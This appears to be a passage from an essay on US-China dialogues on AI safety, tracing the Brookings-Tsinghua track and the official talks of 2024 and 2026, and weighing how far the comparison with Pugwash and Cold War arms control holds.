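The two teams worked quietly and issued no demands like those of IDAIS. They agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also began a glossary. For its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", they compared definitions published by government agencies in each country rather than writing compromise definitions. This was a sensible way to avoid the problem with *anquan*,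 because nobody had to sign a phrase that the other side understood differently.

Brookings does not list the Chinese members in this account, so readers cannot judge how close they are to the state. Tsinghua is a state university, and Fu Ying, the former deputy foreign minister who has signed IDAIS statements, has chaired its security centre. The centre's staff can still criticise Beijing, at least mildly. Xiao (2026), the centre's deputy director, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for official talks. She also criticised American sanctions and quoted Xi with approval. Her article suggests some independence, but does not show what a Chinese member could say in the dialogue on subjects such as the army's use of AI.

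Xiao also writes that researchers worry that joining such exchanges could make later travel harder or bring political trouble for their employers. She recommends meeting online or in third countries.

### The governments start talking

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua helped prepare for the talks. The delegations were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

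That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings and Tsinghua had announced the same understanding months earlier. They could plausibly have had some influence on the leaders, but the idea was not obscure, and Biden and Xi could have reached it without them.

The governments then held no official AI talks until 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to resume them, and the first meeting took place in September. China's commerce ministry announced that the meeting was part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American side. Officials who negotiate over tariffs were therefore also discussing AI, which makes the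 fear of a chips-for-safety bargain easier to understand.

Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that a new dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). The presidents met again in Shenzhen about a week later. Euronews reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

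Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). There is no sign that the United States gave up its chip controls in return. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship.

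Official talks make unofficial dialogues easier to defend politically. A scientist can now say that both presidents have approved discussion of AI risks, which was harder to say in 2025. But the organisers may get less attention, as Pugwash did once the superpowers were negotiating regularly. They also have to make clear that they are not preparing a trade deal, since officials may use what they learn at an unofficial meeting in the next round of trade consultations.

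Unofficial dialogues can still do work that governments may not do well. According to Xiao, companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act. Unofficial meetings can bring them together. They may also outlast official ones when relations deteriorate. China suspended several official dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, while the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua continued through two American administrations and a pandemic.

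### Where the comparison with Pugwash weakens

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and kept the secrets, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make this comparison in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, drawing on an article by Graham Allison and Henry Kissinger. Pugwash could reach decision-makers by inviting scientists whom governments trusted. An AI dialogue also needs people from the companies, and a company researcher who agrees to a safety measure may be unable to persuade their employer or a government to adopt it.

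Commercial stakes also weaken the Cold War case for closed meetings, because AI organisers have to answer suspicions of self-interest as well as disloyalty. Confidentiality helps with suspicions of disloyalty, and Chinese scientists may need it as much as Soviet ones did. But scientists who work for AI companies or own shares in them are also suspected of self-interest, as the biologists at Asilomar were, and closed meetings make that suspicion worse.

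The advice to concentrate on technical questions has also become less reliable. At Pugwash, technical subjects were usually safer than political ones because participants could discuss, for example, sealed seismic stations without revealing much about how to build a bomb. In AI, RAND considers some technical subjects riskier than rules and procedures. IIASA is a closer precedent for this problem than Pugwash, since American officials feared that its Soviet researchers would gain from Western computers and data.

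The United States and China also have far closer economic and scientific ties than the Cold War superpowers had. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017. The dialogues therefore add to existing contact, whereas Pugwash had to establish it in 1957, and a leak could happen through many other contacts. But trade also gives each government something to bargain with, so a safety proposal can look like an attempt to gain a commercial advantage even when that is not its purpose.

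Patient dialogue may also achieve less with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The ABM Treaty came eight years after Americans argued against missile defences at Pugwash, but Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI could change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. They also point out that inspectors could verify nuclear agreements with physical measurements, such as neutron readings that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system is safe.
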